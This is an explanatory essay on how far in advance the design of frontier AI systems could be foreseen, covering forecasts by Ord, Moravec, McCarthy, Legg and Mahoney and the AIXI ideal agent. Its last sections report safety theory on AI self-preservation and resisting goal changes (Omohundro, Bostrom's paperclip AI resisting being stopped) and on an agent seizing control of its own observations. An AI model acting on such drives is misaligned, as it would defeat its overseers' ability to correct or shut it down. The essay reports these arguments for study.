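# How far in advance the architectures of frontier AI systems became foreseeable

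## What it means to foresee the design of an AI system

The architecture of an AI system is the layout of its computation, meaning which processing layers it contains and how they connect. Frontier systems are the most capable general AI systems of their time, and most of today's use the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google published in 2017. Some earlier researchers expected hand-written logical rules, while others expected an idealised calculating agent or a different sort of neural network. How early anyone could have made a better prediction matters for planning as well as for history. People who study AI safety (how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm) often work on machines that do not exist yet, and their results may not carry over if the machines turn out to be of another kind. For example, a method for finding contradictions among a program's logical rules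 cannot be applied to a system that has no such rules.

### The argument from nearsightedness

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered when an hour of work against existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) does the most good. "We are nearsighted with respect to time," he wrote. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how to address it. People can tailor their work to a threat when it is close, so the same labour does more good later, other things being equal.

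Ord gives the example of a researcher who believes AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another risk or another part of AI was more urgent, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation would have done more than technical research. Ord thinks she could be blamed for leaving so much to luck when she could have waited, though not for failing to see the future.

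Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He offered no model or data for the figure, which reflects a particular view of when human-level AI would arrive. In a survey of 174 experts that he cites, the median respondent gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050. Those dates put most of the risk 25 to 35 years away.

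Ord gives several reasons for the loss. The work might address the wrong risk, or the right risk in the wrong way. Others might have done it anyway, or later researchers might do it more easily with better tools. The essay never mentions architectures, but not knowing the architecture is mainly a reason the work might address the right risk in the wrong way. Here, "foresight discount" means the share of its value that safety work loses because nobody can yet see clearly the systems it is meant for. This discount is only part of Ord's nine-tenths loss, and he does not estimate how large a part.

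A made-up calculation gives a feel for what this means. Suppose the four reasons are independent and each multiplies the value of early work by the same factor. The factor must then be about 0.56, since 0.56 multiplied by itself four times over is about 0.1. Perfect knowledge of the future design, if it removed the "wrong way" factor entirely, would lift the value of early work from 0.10 to about 0.18 of its later value. That is a large gain in proportion, but it leaves most of the loss in place. In reality the reasons overlap, because tools for studying a design mostly appear after the design does, and the factors are surely unequal. (The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has separately argued for a bound on what knowing the details can add.)

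Nearsightedness is also only one side of Ord's ledger. He lists four effects that favour early labour:

- Course setting: a movement that is heading the wrong way gains more from turning the sooner it turns.
- Self-improvement: people use a skill for longer if they acquire it early.
- Growth: an hour spent recruiting others might yield a hundred hours of later work.
- Serial depth: some research, like the storeys of a skyscraper, has stages that nobody can start until the one below is finished.

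Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. He concluded that the early years should go mainly to building general resources and choosing a direction, and the later years to specific research. He still wanted some specific research done early, to find out whether a risk was credible and to win academic respect for the subject.

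Ord later added to the essay "a major additional reason" for early specific work, which he credits to a colleague. Nobody knows when the risk will arrive. If it arrives early, few people will have worked on it by then, so each extra hour of work will have counted for more. It therefore makes sense to hedge by doing some specific work earlier than one's best guess of the date would suggest.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord puts his median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from three years to a hundred. By transformative AI he means, loosely, AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. This is not quite the "roughly human level" of the 2014 survey, but the central estimate has fallen from decades to about twelve years, so the loss from nearsightedness should have shrunk too. Ord still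 writes that if transformative AI came in 2035, the core technologies would probably have changed a great deal, because transformers did not exist nine years before he was writing. He therefore advises less enthusiasm for approaches tailored to the specifics of today's world. He also thinks that direct work is more valuable now because safety is neglected, and that this can outweigh the chance that the work pays off too late.

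His inference from the past nine years depends on what counts as a change in the core technologies. The transformer was new in 2017, but researchers were already training large neural networks. The broad features of the design have changed less than the details.

### How developers make a modern system

*Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) describes a logic-inspired paradigm and a brain-inspired one. In the logic-inspired paradigm, people design both the symbolic expressions that hold a machine's knowledge and the rules for reasoning with them. Frontier systems belong to the brain-inspired paradigm, in which people design a learning procedure and the machine learns its internal representations from data.

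A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a non-linear function, commonly f(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero. In a network for images, the first layer typically detects edges and later layers detect combinations of edges that form parts of objects, although no engineer writes these detectors. In their *Nature* review *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to knobs and put their number in a typical system of the time in the hundreds of millions.

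Gradient descent is the method for setting the knobs. The developer defines a number E that measures the network's error. For each weight w, an algorithm works out how E would change if w rose by a tiny amount, and then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers E:

w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is the step size. Training is like walking downhill through a hilly landscape in which height represents the error. In practice the algorithm estimates the slope from a few examples at a time and repeats the step until the error stops falling.

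Choosing what E measures is a separate decision. In supervised learning, people label each example with the right answer, such as "house" or "car" for a photograph, and E is the distance between the network's output and that answer. Labeling takes human effort, which limits the number of labeled examples.

Next-word prediction avoids the limit because the text itself supplies the answers, so any page of writing can serve as training material without anyone labelling it. The network receives the beginning of a passage and gives a probability for each word that might follow. Real systems predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same. The error is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that came next, so a confident wrong guess produces a large error.

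Reinforcement learning trains a network by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely, rather than by giving it right answers to copy. The score may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, developers pre-train a model on enormous amounts of data and then refine it, often with both kinds of reinforcement learning.

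### Five things a forecast can be about

Foreseeing the design of an AI system can therefore mean foreseeing its architecture, its training objective or its scale. The training objective is the quantity that training pushes the weights to improve, and scale is the number of weights and the amount of data and computation. A forecast may also concern the system that developers build around the model, and it may give a date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference between a model and a system with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Scaffolding is the extra software that lets a model plan, use tools and act.

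Someone could predict one of these correctly and still miss the others. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering, are an example. According to the same assessment, most leading models were still transformers, but gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the pre-training stage and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. Someone who had predicted the transformer in full detail could have missed this shift.

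The five also matter to different kinds of safety work. A technique for interpreting a particular type of layer depends on the architecture. Research on systems that exploit flaws in their reward depends on the objective, and would still apply if the layers changed. Rules for what an AI agent may do with a bank account depend mostly on the surrounding system. So a wrong forecast of the architecture might ruin one research programme without affecting another.

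A single prediction about the design of AI systems can be right about a mechanism and wrong about the architecture that uses it. In the last section of their 2015 review, LeCun and two colleagues expected systems for understanding language to improve greatly by learning to attend selectively to one part of a text at a time. Attention did become central, but they had in mind recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. Two years later, the transformer kept attention and dropped recurrence. The three also expected unsupervised learning, which means learning without labels, to become far more important in the longer term, although supervised learning had all the successes at the time. They were right about the training objective, since next-word prediction needs no labels.

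The review's forecast was very accurate if the design is described only as "a large neural network that learns from unlabelled data", but less accurate if it is described in more detail. The review argues for learning without labels on the grounds that humans and animals discover how the world works by observing it, which is a fairly different idea from training on internet text. Elsewhere it reports that recurrent networks had become very good at predicting the next word, then turns to translation as a more complex use. Its section on the future gives no figure for scale and no date for language more exact than "the next few years".

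### What counts as evidence of foresight

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts a statement about future AI as a prediction if events could prove it false, so that someone who believes it must expect a different future from someone who does not. This rules out a good deal of writing about AI. One author forecast an "Omega point" for 2040, but readers cannot check that forecast until they work out what would count as one.

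The wording must also come from before the event. Afterwards, people tend to think the outcome was inevitable and remember their own forecasts as better than they were. Armstrong and colleagues therefore judge a text as originally written, without later clarifications, and against what was known at the time.

How accurate a forecaster appears can depend heavily on who assesses the predictions. One paper tested the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 by splitting them into 172 statements and giving nine volunteers the list in random order. The volunteers allowed two years' grace on the date, and 42 per cent of their 531 assessments were "true" or "weakly true". Counts that Kurzweil commissioned gave 102 correct out of 108, or 127 out of 147. The paper calls 42 per cent impressive because many of the statements were quite specific, but acknowledges that it is hard to judge in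 hindsight how surprising a prediction once was.

Predictions of dates have the worst record. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found them little better than guesses. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 years for non-experts'. Over a third of the predictions put the arrival 15 to 25 years after they were made. One likely cause of the poor record is that people who forecast the arrival of AI almost never get feedback they can learn from.

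Some other forecasts should be more reliable. The same paper separates "grind", progress that comes from applying more effort and resources, from "insight", which needs a new idea. Grind is often predictable, but insight is much harder to predict. The paper's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem still unsolved at the time of writing in 2014, with no obvious way to forecast the date of its solution. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI experts, also notes that single breakthroughs are unpredictable, while longer-term progress in many fields, including computer hardware, has been impressively regular. Scale looks more like grind and a new architecture more like insight, so forecasts of scale should be more accurate than forecasts of architecture.

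Stated probabilities help because they show how confident a forecaster was. Ord reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80 per cent interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Anyone who remembered only "2028" would later judge the forecast unfairly, whether or not such AI arrived that year.

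How people commit their money and careers is another kind of evidence of what they foresaw. A laboratory that puts most of its computing budget into one approach, or a student who spends ten years on it, has more at stake than someone who writes an essay. But the commitment does not show how likely they thought success was. Someone who gives an idea a one in ten chance of working may sensibly back it if success would return thirty times the investment. A commitment is most informative when a dated document records what the person expected and why.

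The remaining danger is judging foresight by a few selected predictions. Thousands of people have written about the future of AI, and some of them were bound to describe something like a modern system. To tell foresight from luck, we have to check what else the same person predicted at the time and what equally well-placed people were predicting. The 2015 review, for example, would seem prescient if a historian quoted only its remark about attention, but mistaken if the historian quoted only its remark about recurrent networks.

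## What AI researchers expected before 2012

Until a deep neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, AI researchers did not agree on what a generally intelligent machine would be made of. Many worked on symbolic AI, the logic-inspired approach of hand-written facts and rules. A smaller group trained neural networks. A few cared less about the method and thought the main obstacle was slow computers. Frontier systems are now neural networks that run on enormous amounts of computing power, but the researchers who were right about one of these ingredients were often wrong about another.

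### Moravec and McCarthy on computing power

Hans Moravec, then a doctoral student at Stanford's AI laboratory, argued for faster computers in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He compared AI to early aviation, writing that flight with a weak engine is "heartbreakingly difficult", but that with enough power anything will fly, and engineers can refine the wings afterwards. He estimated that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times too weak.

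Moravec based his first estimate of the brain's computing power on vision. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the eye as delivering a million-pixel picture ten times a second. He supposed from the thickness of the visual cortex that the brain applies about a thousand simple operations, such as detecting edges, to each picture, or 10,000 picture-wide operations a second. A PDP-10, a typical machine in AI laboratories, needed about 160 seconds for one such operation, so by this estimate the brain was 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times as fast. He then cut this to roughly 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.

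Moravec also estimated the processing capacity of the whole nervous system. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second, which gives 4 × 10¹³ bits per second. A PDP-10 carried out one instruction per microsecond. Specifying the instruction, the register and the memory location took 27 bits, so the computer's upper limit was 2.7 × 10⁷ bits per second. The nervous system's capacity was about 1.5 million times greater. Moravec thought the PDP-10's usable figure was nearer 8.5 × 10⁶, because many sequences of instructions end in the same result. That makes the ratio almost five million.

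The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as microprocessors went into stoves and televisions, and the usual tenfold in the five years after that. By his forecast, a million dollars would buy the computing power of a human brain by about 1986.

He wanted to build a machine from many ordinary processors that exchanged messages, rather than a neural network. People would program it in parallel versions of Lisp and Algol, two programming languages of the time. He thought that statements in such languages were probably the quickest route to human equivalence. His plan did resemble modern systems in one way, since he wanted single commands to add or multiply whole arrays of numbers spread over many processors, which is roughly how today's chips run neural networks.

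John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, replied within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. He thought existing computers could reach it if somebody programmed them well enough, but he granted that the shortest path might well include the millionfold increase Moravec asked for.

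Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, and McCarthy called this "simply false". If such a solution existed for vision, McCarthy pointed out, a slow computer could demonstrate it. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about two days, to process one picture fully, and a newer model would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. This is a good argument against anyone who claims to already have the program. It is weaker against systems that learn, because most of their computation goes into finding the program by processing many pictures, which would have taken too long on the computers of 1976.

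McCarthy also called it "fallacious" to argue for neural nets on the grounds that animals have them. He reasoned that evolution can reach only some of the possible designs, so engineers need not copy it. He added that he might have misunderstood the passage. He probably had, since Moravec was mainly explaining why animals evolved nerves instead of relying on hormones. McCarthy's logic is sound, but it would have been a mistake to ignore neural networks because of it, since they later became the dominant technique.

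Later hardware gives a rough test of the dispute. Moravec's target of a million PDP-10s amounts to about 10¹² instructions per second, and McCarthy's of a billion to 10¹⁵. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, noted in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009) that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could perform about 10¹³ arithmetical operations per second. IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer had passed 10¹⁵ in 2008, and a machine capable of 2 × 10¹⁶ was due in little more than a year. Instructions and arithmetical operations are not quite equivalent, but the comparison suggests that by the end of 2009 a desktop computer had passed Moravec's target and the largest machines had passed McCarthy's. Nobody had built human-level AI by then, so McCarthy was right that the ideas of 1976 were not enough, and Moravec's date was wrong by decades.

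Moravec's account of how AI would progress is a fair description of the field since 2012. He thought the problems were "essentially engineering ones of scale and complexity", which people could solve with incremental improvements and occasional insights. He complained that influential colleagues looked down on this view and wanted to find the laws of intelligence first, as if AI were theoretical physics. McCarthy's belief that the computers of 1976 were powerful enough seems wrong so far. The main memory of a PDP-10 held about nine million bits, too few to store even a small modern language model.

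### What the AGI-09 attendees expected

By 2009 a few researchers used the name artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI as versatile as a person, and they had their own conference. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 participants at the conference's March 2009 meeting in Washington. Eleven were academics, six of them doctoral students. The others included leaders of independent research groups, corporate researchers and a patent attorney. All but four said they were doing AI research.

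The survey asked what the first AGIs would be based on, and offered eight answers:

- neural networks
- probability theory
- logic that allows for uncertainty
- learning by simulated evolution
- a big store of knowledge that people write by hand
- nonlinear dynamical systems
- mathematical theory
- an integrative design that combines several of these

According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a strong majority of the attendees surveyed thought integrative designs were more likely to contribute critically to human-level AI than any narrow technique. The journal article, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel's *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), reports "a majority". Neural networks were on the list of techniques, but no single technique had strong support from more than a few people, and probability theory had the most.

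AGI-09 attendees expected a mixture of different paradigms, with logic or evolutionary search handling part of the reasoning. It is hard to say exactly how wrong they were, because a product such as ChatGPT does combine several components. But the models are all large neural networks, so I would count the forecast wrong about the model. It is too vague about the surrounding system to deserve much credit there.

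They also expected extra funding to make little difference. When asked to imagine $100 billion a year for AGI research (a typo made it $1 billion on some forms), they moved their predicted dates by only a few years. Many thought that progress needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people. Several warned against putting large sums into one approach, and Goertzel and colleagues cite Japan's Fifth Generation project as a well-funded effort that had failed that way. Language models were later developed largely by putting large sums into one approach. One respondent more accurately suggested that a machine might pass a third-grade exam "by advances in natural language processing" without being as intelligent as a third-grade child.

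The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would pass the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human) by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. The sample was small, and AI Impacts points out that people at such a conference are probably highly selected for optimism about dates. At AI@50, a 2006 conference of mostly mainstream researchers, 41 per cent of those polled said computers would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said "never".

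The selection may have affected the answers on design too. Legg wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew kept the term out of their papers because they feared other academics would label them cranks. These researchers might well have avoided a conference with AGI in its name.

### Legg's forecasts of 2009 and 2011

Legg's own forecast is more useful because he gave both a date and a design. In December 2009, while working among neuroscientists at University College London, he thought the brain looked like a sensible design for an AGI, with a cortex that builds up layers of abstraction and a system for reinforcement learning. He believed the reinforcement learning system was already fairly well understood. It used temporal-difference learning, in which a learner corrects its estimate of future reward whenever events turn out better or worse than it expected.

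Legg called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack" and doubted that neuroscientists studying it would be much use to AGI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would provide a substitute within ten years, and he named four lines of work that might do it. Deep belief networks are neural networks whose layers learn one at a time, each finding patterns in the output of the layer below. Temporal graphical models describe how uncertain quantities influence one another over time. Liquid computation sends a signal through a fixed network of artificial neurons and trains only the part that reads out the result. Slow feature analysis searches a stream of data for whatever changes most slowly.

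| Legg's forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Supercomputers reach about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 | Nearly right: the record in 2020 was about 0.44 × 10¹⁸, and a machine passed 10¹⁸ in 2022 |
| Neuroscience of the cortex gives AGI little help for five years or more | Right |
| Deep belief networks and the three other methods lead to a substitute for the cortex | Wrong: none of them is the basis of frontier systems |
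| A powerful "hierarchical temporal generative" model arrives by about 2019 | Right in general terms |
| Reinforcement learning is part of the design | Right |
| Brain research guides the reinforcement learning | Mostly wrong |
| Human-level AGI most likely in 2025, with a mean of 2028 and a 90 per cent range of 2018 to 2036 | Still open |
| A learned "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019 (forecast made in 2011) | Wrong as stated, though the parts existed |

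The fourth row needs some defence. A hierarchical temporal generative model has many levels of abstraction, deals with things that unfold in time and can produce new examples. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fits this description because it had dozens of layers, read text in sequence and wrote more of it. It is less clear whether it could "essentially fill the role of cortex". In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023), Patel asked what language models lacked. Legg compared their weights to synapses in the cortex and their context window, the text they can take in at once, to working memory. He said they still had nothing like the hippocampus, which lets a person hear a name and remember it the next day.

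Many people had told Legg that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, and he had to defend his view against them. Developers now use it to refine language models, but new findings about the brain have had little to do with that. Legg was more far-sighted about hardware, and mentioned a paper in which graphics cards sped up the training of large deep belief networks about a hundredfold. Yet he concluded that computing power was no longer the issue and that the main task was finding the right algorithms. That was at best half right, since the algorithms that worked turned out to need vastly more computation than a good PC could provide.

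Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, immediately objected to the date in a comment below the post. He wrote that equally clever and well-informed people, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, gave very different dates, and that Legg needed to explain why they were wrong to justify putting a 90 per cent probability on an eighteen-year window. Legg answered that hardly anyone followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends together, and that the few he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted that this was probably a biased selection. Shulman was right that Legg was too confident, because Legg had little evidence to justify so narrow a range.

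Legg's central date has held up better. The year 2025 passed without general agreement that human-level AGI had arrived, though Legg had predicted that sceptics would deny it. More recently, he gave even odds that by 2028 there would be an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. So his central date has hardly moved since 2009. It is close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median of 2030 for a more demanding kind of AI, but Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI lies outside Legg's range.

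The late end of Legg's forecast was less stable. On 31 December 2011 he said the forecast was unchanged and described it as a log-normal curve with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. If the curve starts on that day, it reaches 90 per cent probability in about 2036, but in an interview earlier that year he had given 2050 as the 90 per cent point.

He also forecast a proto-AGI within eight years. It would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, nearly all learned rather than programmed, and it would solve simple problems that were new to it. By the end of 2019, researchers had built systems that learned each of these abilities, but no well-known system combined them all. DeepMind's Gato, announced in 2022, was a single network that could caption images, chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it did not handle sound.

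In the 2011 interview, Legg also discussed whether people should work out how to make AI provably safe before building AGI. He said that some theoretical questions were worth studying, but that abstract analysis was bound to be poorly grounded because nobody agreed on how a human-level AI would work. He was confident about the date to within two decades, but did not think anyone knew enough about the design to base much safety work on it.

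### Text compression as a measure of intelligence

The closest forerunner of today's language models came from separate work on predicting text. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked people to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time. In one trial, the guesser got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right. Shannon used such experiments to estimate that English carries about one bit of information per letter (the uncertainty of a coin toss) when long-range patterns are included, compared with 4.7 bits for letters picked at random.

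Shannon also explained why prediction amounts to compression. If the guesser had an identical twin who always made the same guesses, you could send the twin only the letters the guesser got wrong, with a dash for every correct guess, and the twin could rebuild the whole passage. The better the guesser, the less you need to send. Shannon was measuring English, however, and did not offer this as a test for machines.

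Matt Mahoney, a data-compression researcher, did. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009), he argued that perfect text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test. Suppose a machine can work out the probability P(s) that a person would produce any given string of text s. For a question q it can then find the probability of each answer a:

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

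A program that knows the probability P(s) of any string s in human conversation can pick its answers with the same probabilities as people, and so answer as they do. A good compressor also needs P(s), because the shortest code for a string is about log₂ 1/P(s) bits long. That length is the next-word training loss, −log p, summed over the whole text. Mahoney had therefore identified the objective developers now use to pre-train language models, and had given a reason to think it would lead to general ability with language.

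Mahoney also saw that people would not write the model by hand. He noted that they had been trying for fifty years and had spent 22 years on Cyc, a huge hand-built store of common-sense facts. He called it an open question whether a machine could learn language from unlabelled text alone, but thought it probably could, since a blind person can say what colour the sky is after being told.

Mahoney was wrong about how much text to use. His benchmark uses one gigabyte of Wikipedia, about as much language as a person takes in over a lifetime. He argued against using more because a program with a larger collection could count how often phrases occur instead of learning grammar and meaning, though he did want to relax the limits on memory and processing as hardware improved. Modern models train on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). At about four characters per token, one trillion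 tokens is about 4,000 times Mahoney's limit.

Marcus Hutter, who supervised Legg's doctorate and devised AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, funded a contest based on the same idea. The *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, also called the Hutter Prize, offers a share of a nominal €500,000 to anyone who beats the record for compressing that gigabyte of Wikipedia. The record is about 116 megabytes, or 0.93 bits per character, which is close to Shannon's figure, though Wikipedia's formatting makes the comparison inexact. The total includes the decompression program, so nobody can win by hiding the text inside it.

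The same rule shuts out large trained networks, whose weights may take up more space than the text. An entrant can avoid this by submitting only the short training program and letting the network learn as it compresses. Large transformers have achieved record compression this way, but they run too slowly for the contest. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte reduces the total size of the model and compressed text only after about 800 terabytes of text. The essay finds that the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI after twenty years. I think that is right about the contest, though the idea behind it was much better than its rules.

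Legg's 2008 thesis proposed a compression test in which a machine fills in missing words. When Patel reminded him of this in 2023, Legg replied that events had been "very aligned" with the thesis and its approach of first building an excellent sequence predictor, then adding search and a reward signal to make an agent. The comparison has some merit, but he made it after the successful methods were known. His December 2009 forecast did not mention learning from text, and his best guess about methods was deep belief networks.

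### Why the date was easier than the design

Luck may account for some of Legg's success with the date. In 2009 the mode of his forecast was 16 years away and the mean 19, both within the popular range of 15 to 25 years. If people in every decade say "about twenty years", those in one decade will eventually be right. But Legg had already been naming 2025 for ten years without pushing the date back.

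Dates can be easier to predict than designs because a forecaster who extends a trend in computing power does not need to know which method will work, only that some method will once there is enough power to try many of them. Suppose ten candidate designs each have an independent 15 per cent chance of succeeding in a given decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. A forecaster could therefore be fairly confident about the decade and still have only a 15 per cent chance of being right about any particular design.

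This depends on having several separate routes to success. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, say that predictions based on the growth of computing hold only if the forecaster has shown that AI needs no new insight, and that forecasters often skip this step. They accept that the date would be somewhat more predictable if any one of several insights could lead to AI, but they want good grounds for assuming so. If all the routes lack the same necessary thing, they will all fail. In 1976, for example, hardly anyone had a practical way to train a network of many layers, and a thousandfold fall in the price of computing would not have supplied one.

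## Ideal utility maximisers as the early safety theorists' model of AI

The researchers who founded the field of AI safety in the 2000s faced the difficulty Legg described in 2011, that nobody agreed on how a human-level AI would work. Many of them reasoned about an ideal agent instead. This agent has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and it always takes the action with the highest expected score. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* first described AIXI, the most precise version of this agent, in 2000. AIXI combines decision theory, which picks the best action given the odds of each outcome, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which supplies those odds when they are unknown.

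### The AIXI formula

AIXI acts in steps. At step t it takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. It starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings except that some computer program could generate them. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give a formula for its choice that amounts to this:

best action at step t = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

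The letters in round brackets show what each max or Σ ranges over. The formula is easiest to follow from right to left:

- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of a program q that is ℓ(q) bits long. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count for more.
- Σ(q) adds up the weights of all the programs that reproduce the agent's whole past and also lead to one particular future. The total measures how likely that future is. Programs that get the past wrong drop out, which is how AIXI learns.
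- The square brackets hold the total reward in that future, up to m steps ahead.
- Each remaining Σ adds up over the things the environment might do next, and each max assumes that the agent will then respond as well as possible. The arg max at the front returns the action that begins the best plan.

Suppose only two programs still fit everything the agent has seen, one of 10 bits and one of 13. Under the 10-bit program, pulling the left lever gives a reward of 1 and pulling the right gives nothing. Under the 13-bit program, the left lever gives nothing and the right gives 5. The 10-bit program has 8 times the weight of the 13-bit one, so the expected reward is 8/9 for the left lever and 5/9 for the right. The agent therefore pulls the left lever. If it gets nothing, the 10-bit program no longer fits, and the agent pulls the right lever next time.

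Hutter (2003) argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that most, if not all, known aspects of intelligence amount to maximising some utility function, and that it is therefore enough to study goal-driven AI. The utility of his AIXI agent is the sum of its rewards, which he expected people to hand out.

### Why nobody can run AIXI

The formula covers infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever produce its output. A computer could approach AIXI's answer by running more programs for longer, but no one could ever be sure how close it had come.

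Hutter's first remedy was AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long and gives each a time limit t per step. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. AIXItl uses only programs for which it can find a proof that they never overestimate the reward, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It needs time of the order of t × 2^l per step. There are about 10³⁰ possible programs of 100 bits, which is about the length of a dozen characters of text. The search for proofs takes even longer, but is done only once. Hutter wrote that a direct implementation was possible, at best, in toy environments.

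Veness, Hutter and colleagues built a version that ran on an ordinary workstation. They replaced the set of all possible programs with prediction suffix trees, simple models that guess the next bit of experience from a limited number of recent bits, and gave smaller trees more weight. The agent sampled a few hundred possible futures instead of examining them all, concentrating on the actions that had looked best so far. In their largest test, a simplified Pac-Man game, a full search four moves ahead would have covered about 5 × 10²¹ combinations of actions and observations, but the agent used 500 samples per move while learning.

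They tested it on nine small problems. On eight of them, including noughts and crosses and a poker game with three cards, the agent came close to the best possible play, although poker took five million rounds of experience. The ninth, Pac-Man, was much harder. The agent received only 16 bits per step, describing nearby walls, the smell of food and any ghosts in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

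Veness and colleagues were optimistic that the agent would improve with more computing power, but they thought it unrealistic to expect their version to handle real images or sound, because the trees would need a prohibitive amount of experience. Neural networks later overcame this obstacle, so the Pac-Man agent is better evidence that people can build a small approximation of AIXI than that such an approximation would scale up.

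### How the ideal agent entered safety theory

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still be dangerous. He used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them. A system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it improves itself, keeps running and acquires resources. It will also protect its goals from being changed, since a future version with different goals would not pursue the present ones.

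Omohundro concluded that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions, because conflicting goals are wasteful. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he gives the example of a chess program that should also play checkers and must decide how to weigh one game against the other. A system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up where it started with less money. A system whose preferences fit a utility function cannot lose money this way.

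The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) treats the book as the culmination of an era in which safety researchers borrowed tools from decision theory, as other AI researchers were doing. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to stop it. Limiting the goal to a million paperclips does not obviously help, because the AI can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly and may turn the planet into a machine for recounting them.

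The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, based a research programme on the ideal agent. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wanted a precise description of the problem an intelligent agent solves before anyone built such an agent. They compared this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. Nobody can search the whole tree, but the idea let people understand why practical chess programs work.

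Soares and Fallenstein thought AIXI captured a large part of the problem but not all of it. AIXI stands outside its environment and communicates with it through a channel, whereas a real machine is part of the world it reasons about. AIXI also scores what it observes rather than what happens in the world. They thought a very capable agent of this kind would probably seize control of its observations instead of doing what its designers wanted. They gave the example of an agent meant to produce as much diamond as possible. Its designers would have to define diamond in terms of atoms, and the agent would then have to find atoms in whatever model of physics it had learned.

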